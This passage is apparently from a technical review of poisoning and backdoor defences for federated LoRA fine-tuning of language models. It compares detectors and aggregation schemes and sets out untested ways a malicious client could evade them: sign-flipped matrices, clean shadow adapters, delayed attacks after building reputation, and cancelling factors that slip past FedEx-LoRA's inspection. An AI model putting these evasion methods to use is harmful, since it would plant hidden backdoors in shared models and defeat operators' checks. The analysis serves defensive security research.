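The published removal rule also seems too strict for the paper's own data. It removes a smaller group only if that group's similarity exceeds the median for all groups by at least 0.05. The standard setting has only two groups, so the median is the midpoint between them and the gap must be at least 0.10. The paper prints one full similarity map, for 30 clients, nine of them malicious. Average similarity is 0.33 among the attackers, 0.29 among the honest clients, and about 0.24 between the two groups. Clustering could separate these groups, but the gap is only 0.04, so the rule as written would leave the attackers in. The AUC results could still be right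 because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, but the accuracy figures and the protected models depend on it.

### Whether A or B carries the signal

Zhang and colleagues reject B as too volatile, while Tao and colleagues detect almost every attacker from B alone. The two papers differ in nearly everything else as well:

| | Horus | Safe-FedLLM | IndexGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Small image classifiers | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B | BERT, RoBERTa and Llama models, up to 8 billion parameters |
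| Attacks | Wrong labels and five kinds of altered update | Training on harmful answers | Backdoors from poisoned data |
| Layers examined | First layer and classifier | First transformer layer | Query and value adapters |
| Matrix | A | B | Both |
| Measurement | Spread of singular values | Direction of change | Positions of the largest changes |
| Needs labelled attacks | No | Yes | No |

The difference in measurement may be enough to explain the disagreement. Suppose one client's change to B is the column (1, 0) and another's is (0, 1). Each has a single singular value of 1, so a detector that uses only singular values can't distinguish them, while a classifier that uses direction can. B's singular values could therefore be useless for detection even if the direction of its change is very informative.

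Only Zhang and colleagues compare the two matrices directly, and their result applies to their own score. Tao and colleagues report no probe trained on A. Dogani and colleagues don't say how many of the reported positions lie in A and how many in B. The evidence so far supports using A with the Horus score and B with a trained probe, but it doesn't show that either matrix is the better source in general. Testing that would require running both kinds of measurement on both matrices, with the same model and attacks.

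The choice of matrix matters when designing an aggregation rule, because some rules leave the server only one changing matrix. If every client keeps the same frozen A, as in FFA-LoRA, the singular values of A are identical across clients. No client deviates from the average, so the second part of the Horus score becomes zero divided by zero. A probe on B would still have its input and might even work better, because a fixed A removes one cause of drift, though Tao and colleagues didn't test this. IndexGuard would have only the positions in B to compare.

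The reverse problem arises if clients share A and keep B private, for example to personalise their models. Horus could still compute its score, but the step-level and client-level versions of Safe-FedLLM would have nothing to examine. The shadow-level version would work only if clients agreed to upload B from the shadow adapter.

Chen, Guo and colleagues alternate between updating the two matrices to improve accuracy, which would disable each detector in turn. Horus could not detect malicious clients in rounds when A is frozen, and a probe on the main adapter could not detect them when B is frozen. A server that adopts one of these rules to save bandwidth or reduce privacy noise may therefore also disable its defence.

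### Attackers who know the detector

A detector that catches poisoned data relies on learned or assumed patterns in how ordinary training on bad examples changes A and B. A client that writes its own matrices can avoid those patterns by searching for harmful matrices that also pass the detector, much as GAP does with distance limits.

Horus has the broadest evidence here, since five of the six attacks it tests alter the update directly. But the attacks were designed to beat other defences, and none of them takes the Horus score into account. The formulas suggest that an attacker who did so could easily evade detection.

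Suppose an honest client sends B and A, and a malicious client sends B and −A. Changing the sign of a matrix does not change its singular values, so both clients get the same score. The later weighting step compares directions but ignores their sign, so they also get the same weight. But the malicious client's full update is −BA, the opposite of the honest one. If two of ten otherwise identical clients did this, the average A and the global update would both shrink to 0.6 of their proper size.

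An attacker could also leave A alone and put all the harm into B, which the score never examines. The weighting step does look at B, but only at which combination of A's outputs it responds to most strongly. It doesn't look at what B then does with them. A malicious B could respond to the same combination as an honest one, send the result to the wrong outputs and keep its full weight. (Both attacks follow from the published equations. Zhang and colleagues tested neither.)

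Safe-FedLLM offers other openings, also untested:

- The probe examines one layer. A client could train the first layer on harmless data and the other 31 on harmful data.
- The step-level and client-level weights stay fixed after round 20. A client could behave well until then and attack in the remaining 80 rounds with its good reputation intact.
- Each client trains its own shadow adapter. A malicious client could train the shadow on harmless data and the real adapter on harmful data, and the probe would then examine the wrong one.

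The shadow adapter gives by far the best results, with near-perfect detection, but it assumes that a malicious client will also poison the copy that the server inspects. This assumption is reasonable if the client doesn't know its data is bad, but not if the client is trying to avoid detection.

Dogani and colleagues tested attackers who adapt to IndexGuard. In one experiment, malicious clients trained on poisoned data but reported a mixture of honest-looking and poisoned positions. When 50% of the reported positions were poisoned, IndexGuard caught every attacker. At 30% its AUC fell to 0.69, and at 10% to 0.55, close to guessing. Its classification accuracy at 10% was 71.2%, lower than the 80% a server would score by flagging nobody, since six of the 30 clients were attackers.

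Dogani and colleagues argue that this disguise weakens the attack. With the defence switched off, the attack success rate after ten rounds was 55.1% for the best-disguised reports and 82.4% for the most revealing. But a report is only a list of positions, which the server ignores when the defence is off, so changing the report shouldn't affect the attack. Perhaps the attackers also changed their real updates, which the paper doesn't mention. If they didn't, a client could combine the most harmful update with the most innocent-looking report.

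The proposed remedy is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the reported positions come from the client's update without revealing the values. The prototype took about four seconds to produce a proof for a circuit with 32 private inputs, but a real adapter has hundreds of thousands of entries or more. Even at full scale, the proof would only show that the client reported its update honestly, so a malicious client could still design an update whose largest changes fall in ordinary positions.

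Attackers can also avoid resembling one another. When Dogani and colleagues gave malicious clients different triggers, the AUC ranged from 0.833 to 1.0, depending on the mixture, even with a removal rule adapted to this case. However, using different triggers weakened the attack. Three clients with the same trigger reached an attack success rate of nearly 99% by round nine, while three with different triggers averaged only 33% by round ten, because their updates no longer reinforced each other when the server averaged them.

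### Poison spread over honest clients

All three defences try to distinguish malicious clients from benign ones. That distinction may not exist in the attack that Zhao and colleagues studied in February 2026, because poisoned examples from public sources have reached every client's training data.

The trouble comes from what happens when the server compares clients. In a simplified version of their model, client k's update is

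Δₖ = Tₖ + λv,

where Tₖ is what the client learned from its clean data, v is the direction that installs the backdoor, and λ is its strength. If the poison is spread evenly, λv is the same for every client. Subtracting one client's update from another's gives Tᵢ − Tⱼ, and the backdoor has vanished. Averaging all the updates leaves λv at full strength.

Poisoning only 2% of the examples, spread over all ten clients, gave an attack success rate above 70%. The success rate levelled off near 95% once 6% or more of the examples were poisoned. The trigger could be an ordinary word such as "Firstly".

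Concentrating the same kind of poison in fewer clients made the attack weaker and easier to detect. When one client in ten had contaminated data, at a poisoning rate of 10%, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time. With four in ten, it succeeded more than 60% of the time, but only on an undefended server. Since Krum still works while most clients are clean, the abstract's claim that existing defences are "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat is too strong.

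Zhao and colleagues didn't test Horus, Safe-FedLLM or IndexGuard, but Horus and IndexGuard both depend on comparisons between clients. Horus measures deviation from the round's average, which also shifts if every client's A shifts in a similar way. IndexGuard looks for a small, tightly clustered group, but here all the clients share a trigger.

Safe-FedLLM's probe instead compares each client with a fixed boundary learned in advance. In principle it could flag all ten clients at once, although an update from data that is 2% poisoned would be much harder to recognise than one from a client training mainly on harmful answers. Even then, if all the clients' weights fell equally, the average wouldn't change, because the server divides each weight by the total. If trust falls below a set level, the server skips the round, which keeps the backdoor out but also stops the model from learning anything.

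Timing limits what these detectors could do. Zhao and colleagues found that the backdoor's share of the global update rises quickly, peaks and then declines, because a model that has learned the trigger has little left to learn from more poisoned examples. Once it declines, affected clients send updates much like those of clean ones, but the backdoor remains in the shared model. They suggest putting more effort into cleaning the data on the clients, where the poisoned examples are still visible as text.

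## The view that freezing one matrix limits an attacker

A server can also give an attacker fewer parameters to change. If every client must use the same fixed A, a malicious client controls only B, and its updates can affect the model only through directions the server chose. FFA-LoRA works this way, although Sun and colleagues designed it for privacy and tested it only with honest clients. The security argument therefore rests mostly on algebra, which sets a firm limit on the attacker but still lets it do a lot within that limit.

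### How FFA-LoRA works

FFA-LoRA follows the basic federated round, except that the random starting matrix, A₀, never changes and clients train and send only B. In the algorithm in *Improving Parameter-Efficient Federated Learning with Differentially Private Refactorization* (2026), the server adds BA₀ to W after the last round.

A malicious client with weight p in the average contributes exactly pBA₀ to the global update, with no cross terms.

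FFA-LoRA can be much more accurate than ordinary LoRA when noise is added for privacy. Sun and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, a 355-million-parameter model, with three clients whose data had very different mixes of labels. On MNLI, a three-way test of whether one sentence follows from another, FFA-LoRA scored 85.1% and ordinary LoRA 82.0% without privacy noise. With noise at their weakest privacy setting, the scores were 78.8% and 39.5%, where guessing would give about 33%. On film reviews, the two methods scored almost the same with this noise. *Federated LoRA with Sparse Communication* (2024) found ordinary LoRA more accurate than FFA-LoRA in private training that protected a client's whole dataset instead of single examples.

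The privacy mechanism limits an attacker only if the server applies it. In the version by Sun and colleagues, each client clips its own gradients and adds its own noise before sending anything, and a malicious client can skip both steps. In the 2026 algorithm, the server clips every B it receives to a maximum size, so the limit applies to malicious clients too.

### What a fixed A rules out

In a layer with 4,096 inputs and an adapter of rank 16, A₀ reduces each input x to the 16 numbers in A₀x, and the adapter's output depends on x only through those numbers. If A₀x = 0, then BA₀x = 0 for every possible B, so no client can change how this layer responds to x. Such inputs form a 4,080-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional input space.

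More rounds don't let an attacker change W in directions that the frozen matrix rules out. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* proves that FFA-LoRA's total change to W stays in the same subspace throughout training, so the model can never fully reach an ideal change that lies partly outside it. The proof is about how well honest clients can learn, but the same algebra applies to a malicious client that submits any B it chooses.

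Freezing A also prevents the method of hiding an attack that concerns Dong and colleagues, in which A and B each look ordinary but their product is harmful. A client that sends only B can't pair an ordinary-looking B with a reversed A.

Freezing A wouldn't necessarily stop the GAP attack, which moves each matrix slowly towards a harmful target while staying within the range of honest updates. An attacker could train the harmful adapter offline with A₀ fixed, then steer only B towards it. Small changes to B might even add up more reliably than in FedIT, because every round's change is multiplied by the same A₀.

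### A worked example

An input with A₀x exactly zero is very unlikely to occur by chance. In practice, how much freezing the matrix limits an attacker depends on how much of a typical input the projection preserves and what the attacker can do with that part.

Suppose the 16 rows of A₀ are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. Multiplying a random input x of length 1 by A₀ then gives a vector of length about √(16/4096) = 1/16. Sun and colleagues used ordinary random numbers for A₀ in most experiments, but random rows with 4096 entries are nearly at right angles anyway, and accuracy hardly changed when they tried exactly orthogonal rows.

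The attacker wants x to change the layer's output by some vector v, also of length 1. The smallest B that achieves this is

B = v(A₀x)ᵀ / ‖A₀x‖².

Its length is 1/‖A₀x‖, or about 16. If x lay entirely inside the subspace, a B of length 1 would do.

The update also becomes less precise. Among random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the typical overlap is 1/64, but in 16 dimensions it is 1/4. An update aimed at x therefore spills over onto unrelated inputs much more:

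| | Attacker chooses A and B | A₀ is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the update needed for an effect of 1 on x | 1 | about 16 |
| Typical effect on an unrelated random input | about 1/64 | about 1/4 |

The larger B matrix in the first row helps a server with a norm threshold detect the attacker only if honest clients' B matrices are smaller. If the change honest clients want also points in a random direction, their B matrices have to be 16 times larger too, and a threshold loose enough to accept them will also accept the attacker.

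The second row may matter more, because a backdoor that fires at quarter strength on ordinary text is easier to notice. But the attacker can reduce this effect by choosing a B that responds little to the most common ordinary inputs and still responds to what remains of the trigger. Adapters on the query and value matrices of a 32-layer model also give the attacker 64 different projections, and the model's later layers can amplify a partial difference into a clear one.

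The trigger only has to remain distinguishable after projection. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, FFA-LoRA trained by honest clients still classified 94.2% of film reviews correctly at rank 2. If a few random projections per layer preserve enough information to tell positive reviews from negative ones, they will probably preserve enough to detect a rare string.

All of this is inferred from the geometry. Inputs to a real model are not random directions, so the true figures could be better or worse for the attacker.

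### Poisoning experiments with ordinary LoRA

In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) make a related argument for models that one party trains on poisoned data. They use the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example x changes the model's output on another example x′. For the layer they compare, the kernel contains the term xᵀx′ under full fine-tuning and xᵀAᵀAx′ under LoRA. Because AᵀA removes all but r directions, they conclude that LoRA leaves "a smaller search space for the existence of backdoor triggers".

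The analysis holds A at its starting value and B at zero, which makes the term for training A zero. It therefore describes FFA-LoRA better than it describes LoRA with both matrices trained. Because it gives both methods the same kernel, it can't show that freezing A makes LoRA safer.

The experiments partly support the argument. They tested BERT-large on six text-classification tasks, using a short string of punctuation as the trigger. LoRA resisted the backdoor up to 30% better than full fine-tuning on some tasks, and about equally well on a grammar task. But randomly flipping training labels hurt LoRA's performance more than full fine-tuning's, and the gap widened as more labels were flipped. A restriction that hinders backdoors may therefore make it easier to degrade the model's overall performance.

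Liang and colleagues also found that smaller starting values in A improved resistance to backdoors. That advantage would probably disappear against a malicious client that writes its own matrices. Sun and colleagues show that rescaling the adapter in FFA-LoRA has the same effect as changing the learning rate. If the server makes A₀ ten times smaller, poisoned training slows down, but an attacker that chooses B directly can make B ten times larger.

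### Fixed, learned and redrawn matrices

Every client needs A₀ to train B, so the server can't keep it secret. An attacker that joins before training starts can test candidate triggers against A₀ and choose the one that retains the most length when projected. Among 10,000 random directions, the best would retain about 1.7 times the typical length, which reduces the required B from 16 times to about nine times the size needed inside the subspace. The attacker can also look for triggers whose projections differ most from those of ordinary text.

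A server could instead let the clients learn A for a while and then freeze it. Franklin tested such a scheme, ReverseAdaptive, and found that its loss on held-out instructions was 0.0182 lower than FFA-LoRA's, a gap more than twenty times the largest variation between random seeds. But malicious clients take part in the learning phase, so they can help choose the subspace that all clients must then use.

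Franklin's implementation makes this worse. When the server freezes A, it copies the matrix from the first client's upload instead of averaging all the uploads. If that client is malicious, it chooses one factor of the server's adapter. Sending −A, for example, would flip the sign of the whole adapter that the server evaluates. Testing the model should expose such a crude attack, but might miss one that changed only the model's response to the trigger. This risk is inferred from the published procedure, as Franklin's experiments have no malicious clients. In Two-Phase, the version with a preset switching round, the server could avoid the problem by using the A that it broadcast.

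The server could also redraw A₀ at intervals so that an attacker can't plan around one matrix throughout training. *FedSubMuon* (2026), a method for reducing communication, does something similar. Its clients generate random bases from a shared seed and train coefficients for them. At each refresh, the server adds the current update to a running total, resets the coefficients to zero and issues a new seed.

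Redrawing A₀ creates a new basis that generally can't represent the old update, so the server must store that update separately. Ten different A₀ matrices of rank 16 can produce a total update of rank 160, which no longer fits in one small adapter. *FedSubMuon* keeps a log of past seeds and coefficients, and a client that has missed some refreshes has to rebuild those updates one at a time. A similar log for FFA-LoRA would have to include, in each entry, a B with 65,536 numbers for every 4096 × 4096 weight matrix.

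Redrawing A₀ might not improve security much either. Clients must receive the new A₀ before they can train, so an attacker can still fit its B to the current matrix. The total update is also no longer confined to the original subspace, and after 256 random draws of rank 16, the subspaces together would normally span all 4,096 dimensions.

Redrawing A could even make a backdoor more precise. If the attacker builds the same response to x under 16 different matrices, the intended effect adds up, while the accidental effects on other inputs partly cancel. In the worked example, the typical spill would fall from 1/4 to about 1/16. So redrawing prevents the attacker from planning far ahead, but it removes the permanent limit that was the main argument for freezing A.

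### RoLoRA lets the attacker change A every other round

In RoLoRA, the alternating scheme from Chen and colleagues, clients train B in one round and A in the next. All clients share the matrix frozen in each round, so there are no cross terms.

The gain for honest clients can be large. In a small digit-recognition test, accuracy with a frozen A levelled off at around 55%, well below RoLoRA's. Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on five language tasks with rank-4 adapters. With three clients, average accuracy was 88.3% for RoLoRA, 87.5% for FFA-LoRA and 88.2% for separate averaging. With 50 clients, each holding less data, RoLoRA averaged 85.8%, FFA-LoRA 76.5% and separate averaging 70.7%. None of the clients in these experiments was malicious.

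A malicious client in RoLoRA has the same power as in FFA-LoRA when the clients train B. When they train A, it can respond to any input direction it likes, but the shared B limits which outputs it can produce. Suppose the attacker wants the trigger x, again of length 1, to add v to the output, and v is one of the changes that B can produce. It finds a vector w with Bw = v and sends

A + wxᵀ/p,

where p is its weight in the average. If the other clients leave A alone, the average gains exactly wxᵀ and the trigger adds v to the output.

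The restriction to B's outputs may not hinder an attacker much. Honest clients have trained B for the task, so its outputs probably include the kind of change the attacker wants, such as pushing a film review's classification towards "positive". The altered A then stays fixed for the next round, while honest clients train B with it in place. They might undo the change when they next train A, but training on examples unlike the trigger has little effect on it.

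RoLoRA thus gives back much of the freedom that FFA-LoRA removes. The server still has only one changing matrix to check in each round, though a client can prepare a direction in A during one round and exploit it through B in the next. (Nobody appears to have tested this attack.)

### FedSA-LoRA keeps B private

*Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposes FedSA-LoRA, in which clients train both matrices but share only A. The server averages the A matrices into Ā and sends it back. Client i then uses BᵢĀ, so each client has a personalised model.

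The design is based on the idea that A learns general knowledge and B learns what is specific to a client. When three clients trained RoBERTa-large separately, their A matrices were more alike than their B matrices, and the B matrices diverged further as the clients' data became more different. Guo and colleagues also offer a proof that the best A doesn't depend on the client's data, but it assumes that B has an inverse. In LoRA, B has more rows than columns and therefore no inverse, so the measurements are better evidence than the proof.

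A malicious client can't see or directly change another client's B. This makes it hard to make other clients' models produce a specific output, because the same change in Ā affects different clients differently. The attacker can still cause general damage by making Ā less useful to everyone.

There also seems to be a way to plant a targeted backdoor without knowing any private B. The attacker picks an ordinary input x′ and changes the average so that the trigger x gives the same intermediate result:

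Āx = Āx′.

Therefore, BᵢĀx = BᵢĀx′ for every client. Each adapter gives the same output for the trigger as for x′, which might be the wording of a very positive review. The original weights still process the two inputs differently, so the backdoor cannot be stronger than the adapter's response to x′.

The change needed may be fairly small. With 16 orthonormal rows and two random inputs of length 1, the average A must move by about 0.09. One of ten equal clients would have to change its own A by about 0.88, or 22% of its Frobenius norm. If honest clients' A matrices are very similar, a similarity check might detect this. But the server couldn't confirm the attack by testing the model, because without a B it has no complete adapter to run. This attack, too, is inferred from the aggregation rule, not from an experiment.

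### Attack tests on frozen-factor schemes

The closest direct test is *Lorica* (Qi, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which trained image classifiers with LoRA-FA. Like FFA-LoRA, LoRA-FA freezes A and trains B. The "adversarial robustness" in the paper's subtitle means accuracy on images subtly altered to fool the model. The paper tests malicious clients as a separate threat.

Those tests used 15 clients, of which about one or two (5–15%) were malicious. The attackers either trained on wrong labels or altered their updates directly. Lorica's server groups similar clients and discards any whose B lies unusually far from the group's median. Qi and colleagues compared Lorica with Sylva, their earlier system, which trains about twice as many adapter parameters. They gave Sylva two standard defences, the median and the trimmed mean, which reduce the influence of extreme values. Lorica was more accurate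 than Sylva on two image datasets, particularly as the share of malicious clients rose.

The comparison doesn't show that freezing A helped, because the two systems also have different defences, training objectives and ways of weighting clients, any of which could explain the result. It didn't include a version of Lorica that differed only in having a trainable A.

A preliminary experiment in the same paper gives some reason to doubt this view. One of 15 clients trained on wrong labels, and Qi and colleagues plotted each client's adapter parameters after reducing them to three dimensions. The malicious client overlapped with honest clients that had unusual data, so freezing A did not make it stand out in the plot.

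No published experiment appears to run the same attack against frozen-factor aggregation and separate averaging under otherwise equal conditions. Such an experiment could use the threat model from Li and colleagues, in which malicious clients alter both A and B to do as much harm as possible while staying within a set distance of the global model. Against frozen-factor aggregation, the attacker would know A₀ and make the whole change in B. The experiment would also have to measure how well honest clients learn, since a scheme that prevents every client from changing the model much would look secure.

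## The view that the server should combine complete updates

Since only the product BA changes the model, the server could combine the clients' products instead of averaging A and B separately. The usual argument for this is accuracy. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) expands the product of the averages and shows that if client i has weight pᵢ in the average, its own update BᵢAᵢ gets a weight of pᵢ², while each cross term BᵢAⱼ gets pᵢpⱼ. With ten equal clients, the ten real updates get 1% of the weight each, and the 90 cross terms get the other 90%. The paper calls this bias structural and recommends aggregating products.

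Those percentages exaggerate the harm. When the clients' A matrices are nearly the same, BᵢAⱼ is close to BᵢAᵢ, so most cross terms are close to client i's intended update. Combining products is attractive for security because a malicious client's A never multiplies an honest client's B. The malicious client adds p times its own product, whatever the others send.

### How stacking works

With two clients, the stacks in FLoRA, from Wang and colleagues, multiply out as follows (the semicolon separates upper from lower):

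BA = [B₁ B₂] [p₁A₁ ; p₂A₂] = p₁B₁A₁ + p₂B₂A₂.

The columns of B₁ multiply only the rows of A₁, so no cross terms arise. The server applies the weights to only one stack, because weighting both would square them.

In the earlier example, where each of two clients strengthened one link, the stacked B has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the stacked A has rows (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). Their product keeps each link at half strength and creates no others. The drawback is that two rank-1 updates have become one rank-2 update.

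A full round goes as follows:

1. Every client holds the same W and attaches a fresh adapter.
2. Each client trains its adapter and sends both factors to the server.
3. The server stacks the factors and broadcasts the two stacks.
4. Each client adds the stacked product to its own copy of W, throws away the old adapter and starts a new one.

The merge in step 4 keeps the adapter's rank from growing. If ten clients kept training the stacked adapter, its rank would grow tenfold every round, from 16 to 160 to 1,600. *Exact Aggregation for Federated and Efficient Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (Singhal, Ponkshe and Vepakomma, 2024) also points out this problem. With the merge, the model after T rounds is W₀ plus every client's weighted product from every round.

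Honest clients usually benefit when the server combines complete updates. Li and Voigt (2026), in *FRAQ*, compared methods on four text-classification datasets, each split among ten clients in two ways. FLoRA was more accurate than FedIT in seven of the eight cases, by up to eight percentage points. However, Zhang, Hu and Xu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Federated Fine-Tuning with Parallel One-Rank Adaptation*, say that FLoRA has zero aggregation error but argue that its random restarts can hurt local training.

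### What the server can do with separate blocks

FLoRA's server keeps each client's block separate, so it can inspect that client's complete update. Every adapter starts each round at zero, so the update contains only that round's change. In FedIT, a client's product also contains what the adapter learned in earlier rounds, so the server has to subtract the global product before inspecting it, as HMP-GAE does. FLoRA's server can drop a suspected client by leaving out its block and rescaling the remaining weights.

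The server can also remove an update later. If it has kept the client's block, it subtracts p times that client's BA from W, and it can send the correction to clients as one more small pair of matrices. The record for each round is no larger than the client's upload. FedIT's server could keep its uploads too, but cross terms in its aggregate mix each client's contribution with the others'.

Subtracting a poisoned update doesn't fully undo an attack, because honest clients have since trained on the poisoned model. Suppose the poison raised a weight from 0 to 1 and later training lowered it to 0.4. Subtracting the original 1 leaves the weight at −0.6, further from 0 than it was before the subtraction.

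Fresh adapters also create a problem for similarity checks, at least if each client draws its own random A. After one small training step, a client's product is proportional to GAᵀA, where G is its gradient for the whole matrix. Take two clients with identical data and a rank-1 gradient, and give each its own random rank-16 A in a layer with 4,096 inputs. Their products typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, although both clients want the same thing. Sybils that train on the same poison would look just as unrelated, so FoolsGold could miss them. Longer training should bring the updates closer together. The server could also give all clients the same random seed, which the probe in Safe-FedLLM needs anyway. (This is a calculation, not an experimental result.)

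### What the broadcast gives away

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that malicious clients might recover other clients' matrices from the broadcast stack. To address this, they propose cutting every adapter into rank-1 pieces, each made of one column of B and the matching row of A, and stacking all the pieces in random order.

Shuffling makes it harder to tell which pieces belong together, but every piece is still visible. The weights may even reveal the grouping. The rows of a randomly initialized A all have almost the same length, so if training changes them little, a row's length after weighting is roughly proportional to its client's share of the data. A client with 12% of the data would have rows about 1.5 times as long as those of a client with 8%. Row length doesn't reveal the grouping when all clients have equal weight, as they do by default in the FLoRA experiments.

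Under any rule that averages products exactly, an attacker can learn the sum of the honest updates without the stack by subtracting its own contribution from the global change. The stack also reveals how much honest updates vary, which helps an attacker that wants to stay within their range. GAP has to estimate that range from averages, and AugMP assumes that the attacker can see some individual updates. FLoRA's broadcast would give both attacks a sample of updates from the previous round.

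Secure aggregation doesn't fit this design because it hides individual updates, which stacking reveals. *SDFLoRA* (2026) instead reduces this exposure by having each client train a shared module and a private one. The server stacks only the shared modules, with noise added for differential privacy, so malicious clients see less and can't directly change another client's private module.

### Poison in the base weights

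With ordinary LoRA, an operator who distrusts an adapter can delete it and get the original model back. FLoRA merges each round's updates into the base weights W, so deleting the current adapter removes only the newest training. Restoring the pretrained weights removes any poisoned updates, but also everything the model learned from honest clients. Otherwise, the poison stays until later updates counteract it or the server subtracts it.

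Later training may not counteract a backdoor, because examples without the trigger give the model little reason to change how it responds to the trigger. In *Watch Out for the Lifespan*, Vuillod, Moëllic and Dutertre (2025) studied how long backdoors survive in an image classifier fine-tuned by 100 clients. Five malicious clients, with a quarter of their data poisoned, could take part during the first 30 of 1,500 rounds. When the attackers had planted the backdoor as well as possible, it lasted longer at lower LoRA ranks.

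Those clients used ordinary federated averaging, so later rounds kept changing the same A and B. Merging might protect the poison by putting it in weights that no client trains directly, but each fresh adapter also gives honest clients new directions in which to correct it. The FLoRA experiments don't show which effect is stronger, since they had no attackers and ran for at most three rounds.

### Compressing or approximating the exact sum

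The stack gets longer with every participating client. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, 128 clients at rank 16 produce stacks with as many numbers as the full matrix. Several methods therefore try to keep the benefit of combining complete updates while sending less data.

Product averaging with a truncated SVD, as in FlexLoRA, keeps only the strongest directions of the average. In the two-client example, the average has two directions of equal strength, but a rank-1 adapter can hold only one. If client 2 is malicious and makes its update 1% larger, the SVD keeps the malicious direction and drops the honest one. An exact average would keep both, so compression can make the result worse.

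FedEx-LoRA, from Singhal and colleagues, averages the factors separately, as FedIT does, and then adds a correction to W. The correction is the average of the products minus the product of the averages. In the example, separate averaging gives 0.25 in all four positions. The correction has rows (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25), and adding it gives exactly the average of the two clients' updates. Since the correction also has limited rank, the server can send it as two thin matrices, or compress it with an SVD and accept some error.

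When all clients are honest, the correction recovers most of the lost accuracy. Singhal and colleagues trained Llama-3.2 3B on commonsense questions with three clients and reached an average accuracy of 85.99%, compared with 83.57% for FedIT and 86.37% for training on all the data in one place.

The method lets malicious clients choose where their poison ends up. Suppose one client sends B and A and another sends −B and −A, with equal weights. Their matrices cancel in both averages, so the new global adapter contains nothing from either client. But both products are BA, so the correction adds their full combined update to W. A server that inspected only the averaged adapter would miss it. This follows from the published equations, though nobody seems to have tried this attack.

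FraQ, from Li and Voigt, starts from an exact stack and compresses it without building the full-size matrix. It first uses QR factorisation to rewrite one stack as a set of perpendicular directions times a small square matrix. Multiplying the small matrix by the other stack gives the aggregate's coordinates, H. The number of rows in HHᵀ is only the sum of the clients' ranks, and its eigenvalues are the squares of the aggregate's singular values. The server then keeps the fewest directions that account for a chosen share of the sum of those squares, and clients merge the result into W and start fresh adapters.

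In tests with eight clients and a 3-billion-parameter model, compression took 87 milliseconds per round, compared with 197 seconds for FlexLoRA. At a threshold of 95%, FraQ averaged 82.0% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for the full stack, and its download was about a third smaller.

The threshold could also filter out some attacks. Suppose nine honest clients send the same update of size 1, and a tenth client sends a malicious update of size c with completely different input and output directions. The aggregate has singular values 0.9 and 0.1c. At a threshold of 95%, FraQ discards the malicious direction unless c exceeds about 2.1, and at 80% unless it exceeds 4.5. If an attacker relied on many small updates, FraQ would discard the malicious direction each time.

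This works only because the honest clients agree. If all ten updates point in different directions, an 80% threshold keeps about eight of them. The attacker can ensure that its update is kept by making it slightly larger, and the server then drops two honest clients' updates. Li and Voigt tested neither case. However, FraQ usually blends the clients' factors before broadcasting them, so it should reveal less about individual updates than FLoRA's stack does.

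*Communication-Efficient and Accurate Approach for Aggregation in Federated Low-Rank Adaptation* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes FLoRA-NA, an approximation that keeps the download no bigger than FedIT's. The server still averages A and B separately, but it searches for client weights that bring the product of the two averages close to the average of the products. The search can't help in the two-client example, because plain averaging already has the smallest error possible at rank 1. The search also makes each honest client's weight depend on everyone's uploads, and an unusually large malicious product could pull the weights towards itself.

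### Whether factors are valid objects to average

In *Beyond Factor Aggregation*, Chen, Liu and Zhu (2026) object to averaging the factors separately for a reason more basic than accuracy. The same product has infinitely many factor pairs, so if clients wrote the same updates with different factors, FedIT could produce a different global model. They therefore argue that averaging raw factors isn't meaningful, and that a server rule should depend only on the products. FLoRA meets this requirement. *Align Before Aggregation* (2026) proves that rotating the factors changes neither the complete update nor any aggregate built from complete updates.

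The paper's own method, GLoRA, avoids both raw factors and full-size matrices. The server factors each client's B into a matrix U, whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1, and a small second matrix, which it multiplies into A. U describes the output directions that the client's update can change. The server then forms the projector UUᵀ, which is the same however the client factors its update, and averages the projectors using each client's aggregation weight.

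The R strongest directions in that average become a shared basis, U_ref. The server expresses every client's update in this basis and averages the coordinates. The global update is therefore

ΔW = U_ref U_refᵀ Σ pᵢBᵢAᵢ,

which is the exact weighted sum minus any part that lies outside the shared basis. Nothing is lost if R is at least the number of independent output directions across all the clients. From the same stored basis and coordinates, the server can also produce adapters of different ranks.

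GLoRA chooses its basis by how much client weight supports each direction, regardless of the size of the updates. With nine honest clients that agree, one attacker and R = 1, the attacker's separate output direction has 0.1 of the weight against 0.9, so GLoRA drops it however large the malicious update is. A truncated SVD of the average would keep that direction once the malicious update was more than nine times the size of an honest one (c > 9).

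The attacker can avoid the filter by using the honest clients' output directions, which it can read from the last broadcast, and putting the malicious change in A. The filter's basis doesn't depend on A, so an update that maps the trigger to an ordinary output direction passes at full strength. That might be enough for a backdoor that only has to push a text towards an existing label. This conclusion also rests on the published formula rather than an attack experiment.

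### Exact aggregation of a malicious update

Stacking is exact for any matrices a client sends, so if a client's product contains a backdoor, W receives exactly p times that backdoor.

The merge may even make a gradual attack easier to plan. An attacker can train a harmful adapter offline and send a fifth of its complete update in every round. If the attacker's weight is 0.1, after 50 rounds it has added 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 full copy to W, minus whatever honest training has counteracted. It doesn't have to predict any other client's factors, as it would to exploit cross terms.

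No published experiment appears to have run a poisoning attack on FLoRA or FlexLoRA themselves. In their comparison of attacks, Dong and colleagues list four that assume the system combines full updates, but two of these show how indirect the evidence is:

- LoBAM, from Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoBAM*, targets model merging, in which someone combines several finished models into one. They aim to compromise the merged model with a single malicious model, fine-tuned cheaply with LoRA. The models come from separate training runs, so there are no later rounds in which honest clients could dilute the poison.
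- *LoRA-FL* (2025) does attack federated learning, using low-rank adapters to make biased updates resemble honest ones. With 10–20% of participants malicious, it worsened two measures of fairness between social groups by more than 40% without reducing accuracy. It used standard fairness datasets, such as census records, and not language models.

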